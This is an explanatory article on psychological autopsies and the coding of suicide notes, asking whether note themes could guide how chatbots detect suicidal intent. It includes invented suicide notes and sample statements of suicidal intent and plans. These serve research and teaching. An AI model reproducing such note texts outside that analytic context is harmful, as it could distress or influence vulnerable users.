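# Can the coding of suicide notes guide how chatbots detect and respond to suicidal intent?

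## What are a psychological autopsy and a suicide note?

A psychological autopsy is a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from interviews, records and documents. A suicide note is a message from someone who intends to die by suicide, usually for others to read afterwards. The two often come up together because the same psychologists in Los Angeles made both subjects of research in the 1950s, and because investigators carrying out a psychological autopsy read any note they can find. But they are different kinds of evidence. The difference now matters outside coroners' offices because people write about suicide to chatbots, and suicide notes are one of the few collections of text whose writers researchers know to have died by suicide.

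### From notes to autopsies

Thomas Curwen writes in a profile of Edwin Shneidman that he was treating mostly schizophrenic patients at a veterans' hospital in Brentwood, Los Angeles, when the director asked him to write to the widows of two patients who had died by suicide. The request led him to the county coroner's office, where he found hundreds of suicide notes, according to his biography in the Online Archive of California, which dates the start of his interest in suicide to 1949. He and Norman Farberow, another psychologist, began to treat such notes as data. In one early study, they compared 33 genuine notes with 33 simulated ones, which people who were not suicidal had written on request.

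The psychological autopsy grew out of a problem coroners faced. A death certificate has to give both the cause of death, which is what physically ended the life, and the mode, which is natural, accident, suicide or homicide. A body can show the cause plainly but leave the mode unclear, since an accident and a suicide may leave the same physical traces. In his 1977 chapter *The Psychological Autopsy*, Shneidman estimated that between 5 and 20 percent of all deaths needing certification were "equivocal" in this way.

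In 1958 Theodore Curphey, the Chief Medical Examiner-Coroner of Los Angeles County, was reorganising his office and had a number of drug deaths for which neither he nor his toxicologists could determine the mode of death. He invited Shneidman and Farberow, then co-directors of the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, to study the cases with him, and Shneidman named their method the "psychological autopsy". *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy Over 50 Years* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2011) dates its first use to 1960. The coroner had no investigators at that time and relied on police reports, which were often too poor to support a conclusion.

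### How investigators carry one out

Shneidman defined the psychological autopsy as "a thorough retrospective investigation of the intention of the decedent", but his own practice was informal. He telephoned the family, went to the home, and began by asking them broadly what the dead person was like. Depending on the case, he could also talk to a spouse or lover, a parent, a grown child, friends, colleagues, a supervisor or the physician. When people asked him for an outline, he gave them one with sixteen headings and warned them not to follow it slavishly. Some headings cover the person's whole life, including medical and psychiatric history, deaths in the family, personality, usual reactions to stress, relationships, and alcohol and drugs. Others cover the last days and months, including recent upsets, changes in eating and routine, premonitions of death, and the successes and plans that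 he called the "life side".

He preferred indirect questions because he thought direct ones would put a widow on the defensive. To learn whether her husband had lost his appetite, he would ask whether the man had any favourite foods, and wait for her to reach the recent weeks by herself. Interviewers also promised confidentiality so that people would speak openly, as they did with Marilyn Monroe's relatives, friends, business associates and psychiatrist when Curphey appointed a panel of experts after her death in 1962.

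The range of records used has grown since then. *The Psychological Autopsy* (Scott, Swartz and Warburton, 2006), a guide for psychiatrists who do this work, lists psychiatric, medical, employment and school records, police and toxicology reports, insurance papers, the will, private journals, computer drives and any suicide note. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) adds search histories, messages and social media activity. Logs of conversations with a chatbot would also belong among these records.

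In Los Angeles, the people involved meet to judge the mode of death at what the office calls the Mode Conference. A coroner's investigator describes the scene, a medical examiner reports the physical findings, a toxicologist interprets the laboratory results, and a mental health expert presents the psychological autopsy. The chief then makes the final determination based on the group's consensus.

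The reliability of that judgement is disputed. Kaya and colleagues point out that the field has no universally accepted protocol, so the result depends heavily on the individual investigator. They add that investigators have to check sources against one another because the death may change how relatives interpret the past. After a fatal explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989, FBI investigators concluded from a psychological autopsy that a young sailor had caused it deliberately, as an act of suicide and homicide. Twelve psychologists reviewed the work for a congressional committee, and most criticised both its methods and its conclusions.

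Researchers have tried to make the procedure stricter. One group narrowed 55 candidate items to the 16 that best tracked whether a death was self-inflicted and intended. Seventy medical examiners applied the list to 126 recent deaths, and Scott and colleagues report that the results matched all of the certified suicides and 83% of the certified accidents. However, these figures only measure agreement with the earlier death certificates, which may have been wrong.

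Most current research uses the method on deaths that were clearly suicides, to find out what preceded them. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 37 such studies from 23 countries, with 5,633 people who died by suicide and 7,101 controls, who were either living or had died of something else. About 71% of the people who died by suicide had a mental disorder at the time, compared with 22% of the controls. These studies follow a more formal procedure than Shneidman's. For *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*, a study in the Spanish province of Seville, two psychiatrists and two psychologists interviewed relatives or close contacts, typically 3 to 18 months after the death, and the team met to review each case and agree on a diagnosis.

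### Coding a life and coding a text

Psychological autopsies and suicide-note analysis both involve coding, so they are easy to confuse. In a psychological autopsy study, investigators sort information about a person's life, taken from informants and documents, into categories and then count how often each category occurs. *Psychological autopsies*, a study of religious and spiritual factors in suicide, describes this step as routine. An entry such as "recent financial trouble" may rest on a widow's account, a letter from a bank and a remark to a doctor. If these sources conflict, someone has to decide between them.

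Note coding uses only the text of the note. Readers take a coding scheme, a fixed list of categories with rules for applying them, and mark which categories the text contains. An invented note might read, "I'm sorry. Mrs Hall has the spare key. You will all manage better without me." A coder would mark an apology, a practical instruction and perceived burdensomeness (the belief that one is a burden and others would be better off without one). A psychological autopsy investigator with the same note would want to know how long the writer had felt this way, whether he was drinking, what had happened at work that month, and whether the family had noticed anything.

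A psychological autopsy can conclude, for example, that a person was depressed, whereas someone coding a suicide note can record only that the text expresses hopelessness. An autopsy study can also include living controls, because investigators can interview their friends in the same way as the friends of someone who died. People who have no thought of suicide don't leave suicide notes, so Shneidman and Farberow had to ask for simulated ones. The large differences that Favril and colleagues found between cases and controls are therefore evidence about people's lives, and don't show that any scheme for coding notes is valid. A chatbot that receives a message is much closer to the position of the note coder, since it has some text and no relatives to interview.

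### What a note adds to an autopsy, and what it leaves open

A note can outweigh almost everything else in the file when officials decide the mode of death. Shneidman recalled a widow who showed him a note she had hidden from the police, which made the death less equivocal. In *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths*, Rockett, Caine and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of notes on rulings in 17 American states from 2011 to 2013. Investigators had documented a note in 31% of 36,190 suicides and in 1.5% of 4,391 deaths of undetermined intent. With other circumstances held constant, the odds of a suicide ruling were 34 times as high when there was a note. They were 45 times as high for drug deaths, where physical evidence is least conclusive, and 8 times as high for deaths whose outward circumstances already pointed to suicide. These figures show how heavily officials rely on notes,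 but not how accurately notes identify suicide, because the note was part of the evidence for the ruling.

A note also records the writer's own words from close to the time of death, unaltered by other people's memories. How much those words explain depends on what else is known about the writer. *The Psychological Autopsy*, a 1995 overview of the method's legal uses by Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, describes a bank executive whose estate sought workers' compensation. His note focused on his family and his fear that their wealth would dwindle. The claim required proof that an injury at work had left him of unsound mind, and the note did not help establish this. The investigators consulted his wife, secretary, associates and medical records, and found no sign of clinical depression. They then considered the note alongside that history and concluded that his self-esteem had depended on providing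 for his family. That conclusion is plausible, but it is an interpretation that nothing in the note could confirm.

The absence of a note is weak evidence that a death was not a suicide. In a companion analysis of 32,151 suicides, *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note*, Rockett, Caine and colleagues (2018) again found an authenticated note in 31%. Some countries nevertheless require a note before an official may record a suicide. People who leave notes are also unrepresentative of everyone who dies by suicide. In Rockett and colleagues' data, notes were more common among women (38%) than men (30%), and among non-Hispanic white people (33%) than non-Hispanic Black people (20%). Acinas, Robles and Peláez-Fernández (2015), in *Suicide note and the psychological autopsy*, add that highly impulsive deaths often come without a note, because writing one takes some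 forethought. They also mention that a note could be forged to disguise a murder, but consider this a remote possibility.

People who die by suicide more often tell someone of their intent than leave a note. Scott and colleagues summarise a 1959 study of 134 consecutive suicides, in which 69% had communicated their intent, often repeatedly and to several people. In three quarters of the cases, such talk was recent and out of character. The 69% comes from a different period and a much smaller sample than the 31%, so the two can be compared only roughly. Still, what people tell others is closer than a note to what a chatbot receives.

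Even a long, explicit note may not explain the suicide to its reader. Late in his career, Shneidman took up the case of a man he called Arthur, whose note left no doubt that he had died by suicide. According to a review on the site Thor Projects, Arthur's mother asked for the psychological autopsy because she wanted to understand more than she could learn from the note on her own.

### Ideation, intent, plan and attempt

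Four terms recur in this literature, and everyday speech blurs them. The examples are invented.

- Suicidal ideation is thinking about killing oneself, with or without any wish to act on the thought. "I keep thinking about killing myself, but I don't want to do it."
- Suicidal intent is the aim of acting on such thoughts. "I am going to kill myself."
- A plan is a decision about when, where or how. "I have settled on Friday night to end my life, when the house is empty."
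- An attempt is an act by which a person tries to end his or her life and which the person survives. "I tried to kill myself in March, and my brother found me."

A plan is often the best evidence of intent, but a person may have made one long ago and have no intention of using it now. A message about a suicide attempt may refer to one last night or twenty years ago. Scott and colleagues also distinguish motive, the reason for the act, from intent, the resolve to carry it out. A text can give many reasons for suicide without making clear whether the writer has resolved to act.

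Shneidman was dissatisfied with labels such as "attempted" and "threatened" suicide because they don't indicate how strong the impulse was. He proposed rating lethality, the probability that a particular person will die by suicide in the immediate future, by which he meant today, tomorrow or the next day. This is close to what anyone answering a suicidal message needs to know. Coders of genuine suicide notes never have to estimate it, because the writer's suicide is already on record.

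### A chatbot's reply and a separate classifier

A chatbot service can respond to a suicidal message through the language model's reply or through a classifier. The language model writes the chatbot's side of the conversation, and whatever it detects about the user's state shows only in that text, which may be a question, an expression of concern, a crisis line number, or an ordinary answer that misses the point. The classifier is a separate program that assigns a message or the whole conversation to a category such as "suicidal intent" or "none". It writes nothing to the user, and the company running the service decides what happens after a flag, such as a notice with crisis resources, a switch to a more cautious model, or a staff review. The model may reply with care to a message the classifier missed, or the classifier may flag one the model treated as routine. Evaluators can score a classifier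 by counting its hits and false alarms, which is important when suicidal users are a small minority, but they have to judge whether a reply was a good thing to say. Coding suicide notes resembles the classifier's task, since both attach labels from a fixed list to a text. Unlike the reader of a suicide note, the model can ask the writer a question and get an answer.

The question is whether the categories researchers have found in suicide notes can help a classifier or model recognise suicidal intent in a living person's messages and respond to it well.

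## How have researchers coded suicide notes, and what did they find?

Researchers have coded suicide notes in two main ways. In content coding, readers record what the writer wrote, such as an apology, a goodbye or a request about the funeral. In theory-based coding, readers judge whether a note fits statements drawn from a psychological theory of suicide. For example, a content coder marks "I can't go on like this" as a stated reason for the suicide, while a theory-based coder may take it as evidence of unbearable psychological pain.

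In *Suicide Notes*, Belli, Trentarossi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the qualitative methods researchers have used to study notes. The most common included psychologist Antoon Leenaars's theory-based scheme, thematic analysis, grounded theory (in which researchers build categories from the notes as they read) and LIWC, a computer program that counts words by category.

### Counting explicit content

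For content coding, several readers practise applying the coding scheme to the same notes until they mostly agree. They then code the sample separately, ideally without knowing anything about the writers, compare results and settle their disagreements. Finally, the researchers report the percentage of notes that contain each category.

Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández (2016), in *Profiling Chilean Suicide Note-Writers through Content Analysis*, followed this procedure with 203 notes by 96 people. Chile had no archive of suicide notes, so they searched the files of every suicide that the investigative police registered from 2010 to 2012. They took their categories from a 1969 study by Darbonne, which they adapted for Latin American writers. The categories cover the person addressed, the reasons given, feelings and attitudes, how clearly the writer was thinking, specific content such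 as instructions, and the general focus of the note. Three clinical psychologists coded the notes without any information about the writers, and their agreement was 93.5%.

The psychologists found instructions about money, children, belongings or the funeral in 29% of the notes, and a goodbye in 26%. Instructions were the most frequent content only within one group of categories, although the paper describes them as the most frequent content. Among the feelings, the psychologists marked forgiveness, love, affection or idealisation in 70% of notes, an attitude of escape or farewell in 42%, hostility, revenge or blame of others in 17%, and self-blame in 4%. A third of the notes gave no reason for the suicide. About a quarter gave a marital or other relationship problem, and nearly as many gave a lack of purpose or hope. Few gave health problems or old age (4%) or money or unemployment (3%)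 as a reason.

The psychologists also judged that every note showed logical thinking and that 98% were clear and well structured. Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández take this to support the view that suicide is mainly a rational, determined act. The inference is weak, because people who die impulsively often leave no note. Gotti, Turolla and colleagues (2026), in *Who leaves a suicide note?*, suggest that people in a very disorganised state may also often leave no note, though they add that nobody has tested this.

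Tuckman and colleagues used a simpler scheme in *Emotional Content of Suicide Notes*, an analysis of notes by 165 people who died by suicide in Philadelphia over five years. Over half of the notes showed positive feeling, such as gratitude, affection or concern for other people's welfare, while 24% showed hostile or negative feeling and 25% were neutral. The 24% includes feelings that writers directed at themselves, so it doesn't measure anger at other people alone. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each note received a single label, although a note can mix affection with resentment.

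In *Suicide note themes and suicide prevention*, Foster (2003) examined 42 notes from a large psychological autopsy study in Northern Ireland. The most common themes were apology or shame (74%), love for those left behind (60%) and the feeling that life was too much to bear (48%). Instructions about practical affairs appeared in 36% of the notes, and hopelessness and advice for the survivors each appeared in 21%.

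Because the notes came from a psychological autopsy study, Foster could also compare them with what investigators had learned about each writer's health. Notes by people with major depression were more likely to contain instructions (67%, against 19% for other writers) and to express hopelessness (40% against 11%). Apology or shame was less common in notes by people who had harmed themselves before (58%, against 87% for other writers). The percentages imply that only 15 writers had major depression, so these comparisons rest on a very small sample.

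Foster argued that so much apology suggests the writers might have welcomed another solution to their problems. That may be true of some, but someone who had firmly decided to die and expected their death to hurt their family would have just as much reason to apologise.

These results differ most from those of a Spanish study. Mejías-Martín, Martí-García and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding for Prevention*, coded forensic records from the province of Granada, in which 105 of 286 people had left a note. Two researchers developed the categories and coded the texts, and two outside researchers checked the categories with them. The paper reports no discrepancies between researchers and gives no agreement statistic.

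| Content | Foster, Northern Ireland (42 notes) | Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández, Chile (203 notes) | Mejías-Martín and colleagues, Granada (105 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology or request for forgiveness | 74% (with shame) | Coded together with love | 16% |
| Love or affection | 60% | 70% (with forgiveness and idealisation) | 8% |
| Goodbye | Not among the reported themes | 26% | 39% |
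| Practical instructions | 36% | 29% | 16% |
| Explanation for the suicide | No overall figure | 67% | 27% |
| Hostility or blame of others | Not among the reported themes | 17% | 5% |

The Granada study probably found much less affection for family than the studies in Chile and Northern Ireland because its coders seldom saw the actual notes. The files contained a word-for-word transcript in only 18 of the 105 cases. For the others, the coders had only an investigator's summary or passing reference. A description such as "farewell note to his son" records the goodbye but leaves out any expression of love in the note. Category definitions also affect the results. Foster's apology category, for example, includes shame, which a writer may express without apologising.

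The literature supports a rough ranking of themes more strongly than it supports any single percentage. When coders have the full text, affection is common and hostility appears in a minority of notes. Apology can be very common, as it was in Foster's sample. About a third of notes contain practical instructions, and many writers give no explanation.

### Leenaars's scheme

Counting themes in notes does not explain why someone died. Knowing that the word "love" often appears, for example, reveals little about the writers' state of mind. Leenaars therefore tried to test theories of suicide against notes by turning each theory into "protocol sentences", short statements specific enough for a judge to look for in a text. In an early version, *A Predictive Approach to the Study of Manifest Content in Suicide Notes*, Leenaars and Balance used ten sentences each from the theories of Ludwig Binswanger,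 Sigmund Freud and George Kelly. They used another 50, based on Shneidman's work, in *An Empirical Investigation of Shneidman's Formulations Regarding Suicide*.

Chávez-Hernández, Leenaars and colleagues (2009), in *Suicide notes from Mexico and the United States*, describe how Leenaars developed the final list. He began with 100 sentences from ten theorists and had judges mark which ones matched the notes in various samples. He kept 23 sentences that matched notes unusually often and 17 that distinguished genuine notes from simulated ones. Five sentences met both conditions, so the final list had 35. He then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, to arrange them under eight headings. Five headings concern the writer's inner state and three concern relationships. Leenaars, Lester and colleagues (1992) used the eight headings to compare the notes of people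 who died with those of people who survived an attempt.

A judge applies the scheme by reading the whole note and deciding, for each of the 35 sentences, whether the note contains matching content. Chávez-Hernández and colleagues did this with 51 notes from the Mexican state of Guanajuato and 51 from Los Angeles, matched by the writers' age and sex. Two clinical psychologists studied the meaning of the sentences and practised until their agreement passed 80%. They then coded the notes independently, without knowing the writers' age or sex. Their agreement was 90% for the Mexican notes and 91.5% for the American ones.

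| Heading | Meaning in plain terms | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbearable psychological pain | The writer is suffering so much that death seems a relief | 73% | 73% |
| Cognitive constriction | Strong emotion or past trauma has narrowed the writer's thinking, so that he or she sees few options | 29% | 29% |
| Indirect expressions | The writer has mixed feelings, turns anger inwards or seems to have motives he or she is unaware of | 69% | 65% |
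| Inability to adjust | The writer feels too weak or too unwell to cope with difficulties | 36% | 40% |
| Ego | The writer has a weakened sense of self, little constructive drive or a harsh conscience | 31% | 18% |
| Interpersonal relations | The writer has unresolved problems or unmet needs in close relationships | 57% | 44% |
| Rejection-aggression | The writer has suffered a loss or rejection and feels anger at someone else or at himself or herself | 50% | 31% |
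| Identification-egression | The writer is strongly attached to a person or ideal, or wants to get away from life ("egression" means departure) | 61% | 69% |

The 61% figure for identification-egression in the Mexican notes is uncertain, because the paper also gives a count of 37 notes, which would be 73%. Within the headings, the judges marked suicide as a relief in 59% of the notes in each sample, and as an escape in 55% of the Mexican notes and 67% of the American ones.

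One of the most frequent sentences concerns unconscious motives. The judges concluded that the writer probably had more reasons for suicide than he or she was aware of in 59% of the Mexican notes and 63% of the American ones. Writers can't state motives they are unaware of, so the judges must have inferred them from their clinical knowledge and the theory they had studied for the task. Two psychologists trained on the same literature may well make the same inference whether or not the dead person had such motives, and their agreement then shows only that the training worked.

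Judges may also find it harder to agree when they use a different list. *Understanding and differentiating late adulthood suicide within a life-span developmental perspective* used 48 protocol sentences about suicide in later life to study notes by older and younger adults. Two practising psychologists coded 40 notes and then another 60, and their average concordance was 0.78.

Niveau, Frioud and colleagues (2019) applied Leenaars's method to 78 notes collected in Geneva between 2006 and 2014, again with two independent raters. The headings the raters marked most often were inability to adjust, rejection-aggression, unbearable pain and ego. This order is quite different from the one in Mexico and the United States, although the researchers regard their results as confirmation of earlier research. Unbearable pain is the only heading among the top four in all three samples, and ego was near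 the bottom in the other two. The percentages alone can't show whether people in Geneva wrote about different things or the Geneva raters had a different idea of what counts as a weakened ego.

A theory can also fit the notes because its categories are very broad. In *Content Analysis of Suicide Notes as a Test of the Motivational Component*, Rogers and Bromley coded 40 notes for four kinds of motive: psychological, relational, spiritual and somatic (concerning the body). They could classify content in 39 of them, most often as psychological and least often as somatic, and considered this general support for the theory. But the four categories cover most of what anyone might write about a serious decision, so classifying content in 39 of 40 notes is a fairly easy test of the theory.

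### Burdensomeness and belonging

Thomas Joiner, a psychologist, set out the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005. He argued that people come to want to die when they feel both that they are a burden (perceived burdensomeness) and that they do not belong (thwarted belongingness). In later versions of the theory, perceived burdensomeness also includes self-hatred. Thwarted belongingness combines loneliness with the sense of having no mutually caring relationships. In Joiner's account, people who want to die make a serious attempt only if they have also acquired the capability for suicide, meaning a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. They acquire it through repeated exposure to painful or frightening events such as earlier attempts, abuse or combat.

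Fernández-Cabana, Ceballos-Espinoza and colleagues (2015), in *Suicide notes*, looked for these factors in the notes of 80 people who died in Chile between January 2010 and June 2012. They marked burdensomeness if the writer mentioned being an emotional, financial or other burden, thought others would be better off, or expected the death to do some good. They marked thwarted belongingness if the writer felt isolated, lonely or out of place, or if the suicide was related to a recent loss. The rule about loss is broad, because a widower can grieve for his wife and still feel that he belongs to his family.

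A clinical psychologist, a forensic psychologist and a psychiatrist each rated the factors as clearly present, possibly present or absent. They agreed completely on 62 of the 80 cases, then met to discuss the rest. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was between 0.8 and 0.92, which is high for judgements of this kind. After discussion, they found thwarted belongingness in 42.5% of cases and burdensomeness in 35%, counting "possibly present" as present.

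Fernández-Cabana and colleagues emphasise that at least one factor appeared in 60% of the cases. But Joiner's theory requires both factors together, and the raters found both in only 14 of the 80 cases (17.5%). If the two factors were unrelated, about 12 cases would contain both by chance (0.425 × 0.35 × 80). The notes therefore offer little evidence for the combination, but they don't refute the theory either, since a person may feel like a burden and not mention it in a farewell to the family.

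The raters could not code acquired capability from the text, so they counted it as present if the file recorded an earlier suicide attempt or a suicide in the family of origin, which was true of 14 people. Someone who has only a note or a message does not have this evidence.

Other researchers found burdensomeness less often. Fernández-Cabana and colleagues summarise a 2012 study in which Gunn and others found thwarted belongingness in 31% of 261 notes, burdensomeness in 10% and both in 4%. In another 2012 analysis, Lester and Gunn examined 664 notes, including some from people who survived an attempt and 33 simulated ones. They found thwarted belongingness in 42.5%, burdensomeness in 15.5% and both in 9.5%.

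The two Chilean studies show how much the results depend on the coding rule. Both used files from the same police force for overlapping years, and Ceballos-Espinoza worked on both. In the content study, coders looked for a stated reason in each note, and only 3% of notes gave guilt or the benefit of others as the reason for the suicide. In the study of the interpersonal theory, Fernández-Cabana and colleagues found burdensomeness in 35% of cases. They counted any reference to being a burden and classified cases by person rather than by note.

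Texts in which the raters found burdensomeness were also longer, with a median of 336 words against 95 for those without it. The medians for thwarted belongingness were similar (338 words against 99). Writers who mention these feelings may have more to explain. A longer text also gives a coder more chances to find a theme, so the absence of a theme from a few lines means less than its absence from several pages.

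Ishikawa, Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Apologies in Crisis*, note that apology is common in suicide notes from several cultures and interpret it as an expression of feeling like a burden. Apology and feeling like a burden probably overlap, but they can't be the same thing. In Foster's sample, 74% of the notes contained apology or shame, while the theme of being a burden was rare except in the oldest writers' notes. A person can apologise for the pain their death will cause without believing that anyone will be better off.

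### An invented note under both schemes

The following note is invented.

> Tom, I'm sorry. I've hardly slept since I lost the job and I can't carry this any further. There is nothing left to try. I just want some quiet. You and the girls will have an easier time without me to look after. Perhaps your mother will be pleased now. The car papers are in the blue folder. I love you all. Ruth

A content coder searches a suicide note for anything on the list. A judge using Leenaars's scheme reads the whole note and then goes through the protocol sentences, but the table shows which words would probably support each heading.

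| Words in the note | Content coding | Leenaars's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | Apology | Possibly ego (a harsh conscience) |
| "I've hardly slept since I lost the job and I can't carry this any further" | Reason: unemployment, inability to go on | Unbearable pain, inability to adjust |
| "There is nothing left to try" | Hopelessness | Cognitive constriction |
| "I just want some quiet" | Wish to escape | Identification-egression, unbearable pain |
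| "You and the girls will have an easier time without me to look after" | Reason: benefit of others | No heading of its own |
| "Perhaps your mother will be pleased now" | Possibly hostility | Possibly rejection-aggression |
| "The car papers are in the blue folder" | Practical instruction | None |
| "I love you all" | Love | Possibly indirect expressions, if the judge also finds resentment |

Leenaars's eight headings don't include a separate one for burdensomeness, which a coder using Joiner's theory would mark immediately. They also have no place for the car papers, which fall under one of the more reliable content categories. A coder who used only one of the schemes would miss part of what Ruth wrote.

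Two careful raters could disagree about several lines. The remark about Tom's mother is the hardest to code. One rater may hear bitterness and mark it as hostility, and as rejection-aggression in Leenaars's scheme. Another may think Ruth sincerely believes her mother-in-law will be relieved, and mark it as a further sign of burdensomeness. The note doesn't contain enough to show which reading is right, though Tom might know from how Ruth usually talked about his mother.

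Coders could also differ over "There is nothing left to try". It sounds like constricted thinking, but Ruth still thought about the car papers. One of Leenaars's sentences under this heading applies only if the writer focuses solely on grief and related topics, and the judges found such a focus in just three of the 102 Mexican and American notes. Some disagreements are more trivial. The sentence about the folder is grammatically a statement, so coders need a rule on whether it counts as an instruction. Ruth never says goodbye, though a lenient coder might accept "I love you all" as a farewell.

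Suppose that two judges apply the 35 protocol sentences to this note. One marks six of them as present and the other marks five, and four of these are the same. They disagree on three sentences and agree on 32, so their agreement is 91%. But 28 of the 32 are sentences that neither judge marked. If both had placed their marks at random, they would still have agreed about 73% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

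κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.914 − 0.735) / (1 − 0.735) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An agreement of 91% can therefore correspond to a kappa of 0.68, which is decent but much less impressive. The 93.5% agreement in the Chilean content study may likewise make the coding look more reliable than it was, especially for rare categories such as self-blame. Two judges who each marked self-blame in a random 4% of notes would agree about 92% of the time. The kappas reported by Fernández-Cabana and colleagues are better evidence of agreement, although they cover only two categories and the three raters also co-wrote the study.

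### Differences by age, sex and culture

Older people write less emotional notes, which is the clearest pattern with age. Tuckman and colleagues found that people aged 45 and over expressed less feeling of any kind and more often wrote neutral notes. In the Chilean content study, positive feelings became less common with age, and a focus on final wishes was 2.8 times as common among people aged 45 and over. Fernández-Cabana and colleagues used LIWC and found that emotional words made up 11.6% of the text in notes by people aged 30 or under, but 6.1% in notes by people over 60. The older group used more words about money and work.

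However, Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández also found aggression towards others far more often in notes by people aged 35 and over than in those by younger people. Rogers and Bromley found more psychological motives and fewer spiritual ones among their older writers.

Cuperfain, Furqan and colleagues, in *A qualitative analysis of suicide notes to understand suicidality in older adults*, examined 29 notes from Toronto by people aged 65 and over, with an average age of 76. The notes ranged from 6 to 1,095 words. The researchers used grounded theory, which meant labelling the notes line by line and combining related labels into broader themes rather than starting with a fixed list. The four themes were burdensomeness or guilt, mental illness, loneliness or isolation, and poor physical health or disability. The writers repeatedly mentioned pain, poor sleep, being sorry and being unable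 to go on. This method gives a fuller account than a table of percentages of how these problems combine in a person's life. However, the study had no younger group for comparison, and loneliness and guilt also occur in younger people's notes.

It remains uncertain whether burdensomeness is especially common in old age. In Foster's study, 40% of notes by elderly people mentioned being a burden, compared with 3% of the others. These percentages are consistent with two notes out of five and one out of 37, so one more such note in either group would noticeably change the comparison. Fernández-Cabana and colleagues found no relationship with age, though they had only 15 people over 60. Gunn's larger study also found no relationship with age, but it did find burdensomeness more often in notes by women.

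Results for men and women are also mixed. Coster and Lester coded the emotions in 86 notes and found that, after a relationship ended, men were more likely to write about guilt and women about hurt. In *Their final words* (2024), a study of 49 American notes, four raters worked towards a consensus on each writer's motives and found that men often mentioned financial hardship. In Granada, 20% of the men who left notes asked for forgiveness in them (16 men), compared with 4% of the women (one woman). However, Chávez-Hernández and colleagues report that earlier work with Leenaars's scheme found considerable differences by age but none by sex. In Geneva, Niveau and colleagues found very few differences by age, gender, socio-economic status or religion.

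The contradictions may come partly from the statistics. Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández reported 24 significant differences by sex, age and marital status, but they compared a long list of categories across many groups, so some of these differences would appear by chance. They also treated each of the 203 notes as a separate case, although 36 of the 96 people had written more than one. Someone who left five angry notes counted five times towards the anger of their age group. The same caution applies to their finding that married people and those in stable relationships were three times as likely as single people to express hostility. Tuckman and colleagues had found the most hostility among people who were separated or divorced.

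Comparisons between countries have mostly found similarities. Chávez-Hernández and colleagues found no significant difference between Mexican and American notes on any of Leenaars's eight headings. Two of the 35 sentences differed, and on both, Mexican writers were less likely to present suicide as a way out of their problems. But 43 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives by chance, so these differences may not be real. *A Thematic Comparison of Suicide Notes*, by O'Connor and Leenaars, examined 60 notes from Northern Ireland and the United States and also found more similarities than differences. The two differences it found concerned relationships, which seemed to matter more in the Northern Irish notes. Earlier comparisons with Canada, Germany, Hungary and Australia also found mostly similarities, but Russian notes contained more aggression, revenge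 and wish to escape.

The evidence is not strong enough to support the conclusion Chávez-Hernández and colleagues draw from this, that "the suicidal mind is the suicidal mind" in any country. With 51 notes on each side, a study can easily miss a moderate difference, and even the fairly large gap in rejection-aggression between Mexico (50%) and the United States (31%) was not significant. Leenaars's headings are also so general that the scheme would record the same result for Mexican and American writers who were both in unbearable pain, even if their reasons and words were quite different. All of the comparisons up to 2009 used the same set of American notes, from suicide files in Los Angeles, so they are less independent of one another than they might appear from the number of countries.

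## Do the coded features mark suicidal intent?

A theme can be common in suicide notes without being a sign of suicidal intent. Most notes are letters to people the writer loves, so affection is common in them, but it is also common in birthday letters. A theme is evidence of intent only if people who intend to die by suicide write about it more often than other people do. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

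likelihood ratio = (share of suicidal writers' texts with the theme) / (share of other writers' texts with the theme)

A ratio of 4 means the theme is four times as common in texts by suicidal writers as in texts by other writers, and a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence either way. The ratio depends on who the other writers are. Researchers have mostly used healthy volunteers who wrote simulated notes, or people who survived a suicide attempt.

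### Genuine and simulated notes

Much of this research uses the same 66 texts, the genuine and simulated notes that Shneidman and Farberow collected in Los Angeles. The genuine notes date from 1945 to 1953, and each is paired with a simulated note by a volunteer of similar age and occupation. *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues, 2010) reports that all the writers were white Protestant men aged 25 to 59. Volunteers who seemed to have a personality disorder or a tendency towards morbid thoughts were asked to write about the happiest day of their life instead, and the researchers discarded those texts. The comparison group was therefore healthier than the general public.

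*Genuine and Simulated Suicide Notes* (Ioannou and Debowska, 2014) coded these notes for 74 features. The table shows how many notes of each kind contained some of the main features. The paper doesn't print all of these counts, but the rest can be calculated from its percentages and chi-square statistics.

| Feature | Genuine notes (of 33) | Simulated notes (of 33) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
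| Apology | 16 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Love | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Constricted, either-or thinking | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Instructions | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Goodbye | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Anger | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Being a burden | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

Apology and love are among the most common themes in genuine suicide notes, but they barely distinguish those notes from ones simulated by healthy volunteers. The volunteers evidently know that suicide notes tend to contain these themes. They could also imitate constricted thinking, which Shneidman considered one of the processes that lead to suicide.

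Instructions and goodbyes distinguish the groups better. Shneidman and Farberow had already noticed the difference in instructions, and argued that a person about to die has accepted that he will soon be gone, so he tells others what he won't be there to do, while a volunteer doesn't imagine his own absence. That is plausible, but a volunteer also doesn't need to put his household in order, and no wife will read his note. Instructions may therefore distinguish a real letter from an exercise, whether or not the letter's writer is suicidal.

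The numbers are also too small for precise ratios; the true ratio for goodbyes could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11. Ioannou and Debowska found significant differences on 12 of their 74 features, but chance alone would produce about four. The result for anger is particularly doubtful because they report that Gregory, who studied the same notes in 1999, associated strong negative emotions such as anger with the simulated ones. Since the notes were identical, the disagreement must come from how the researchers defined and counted anger.

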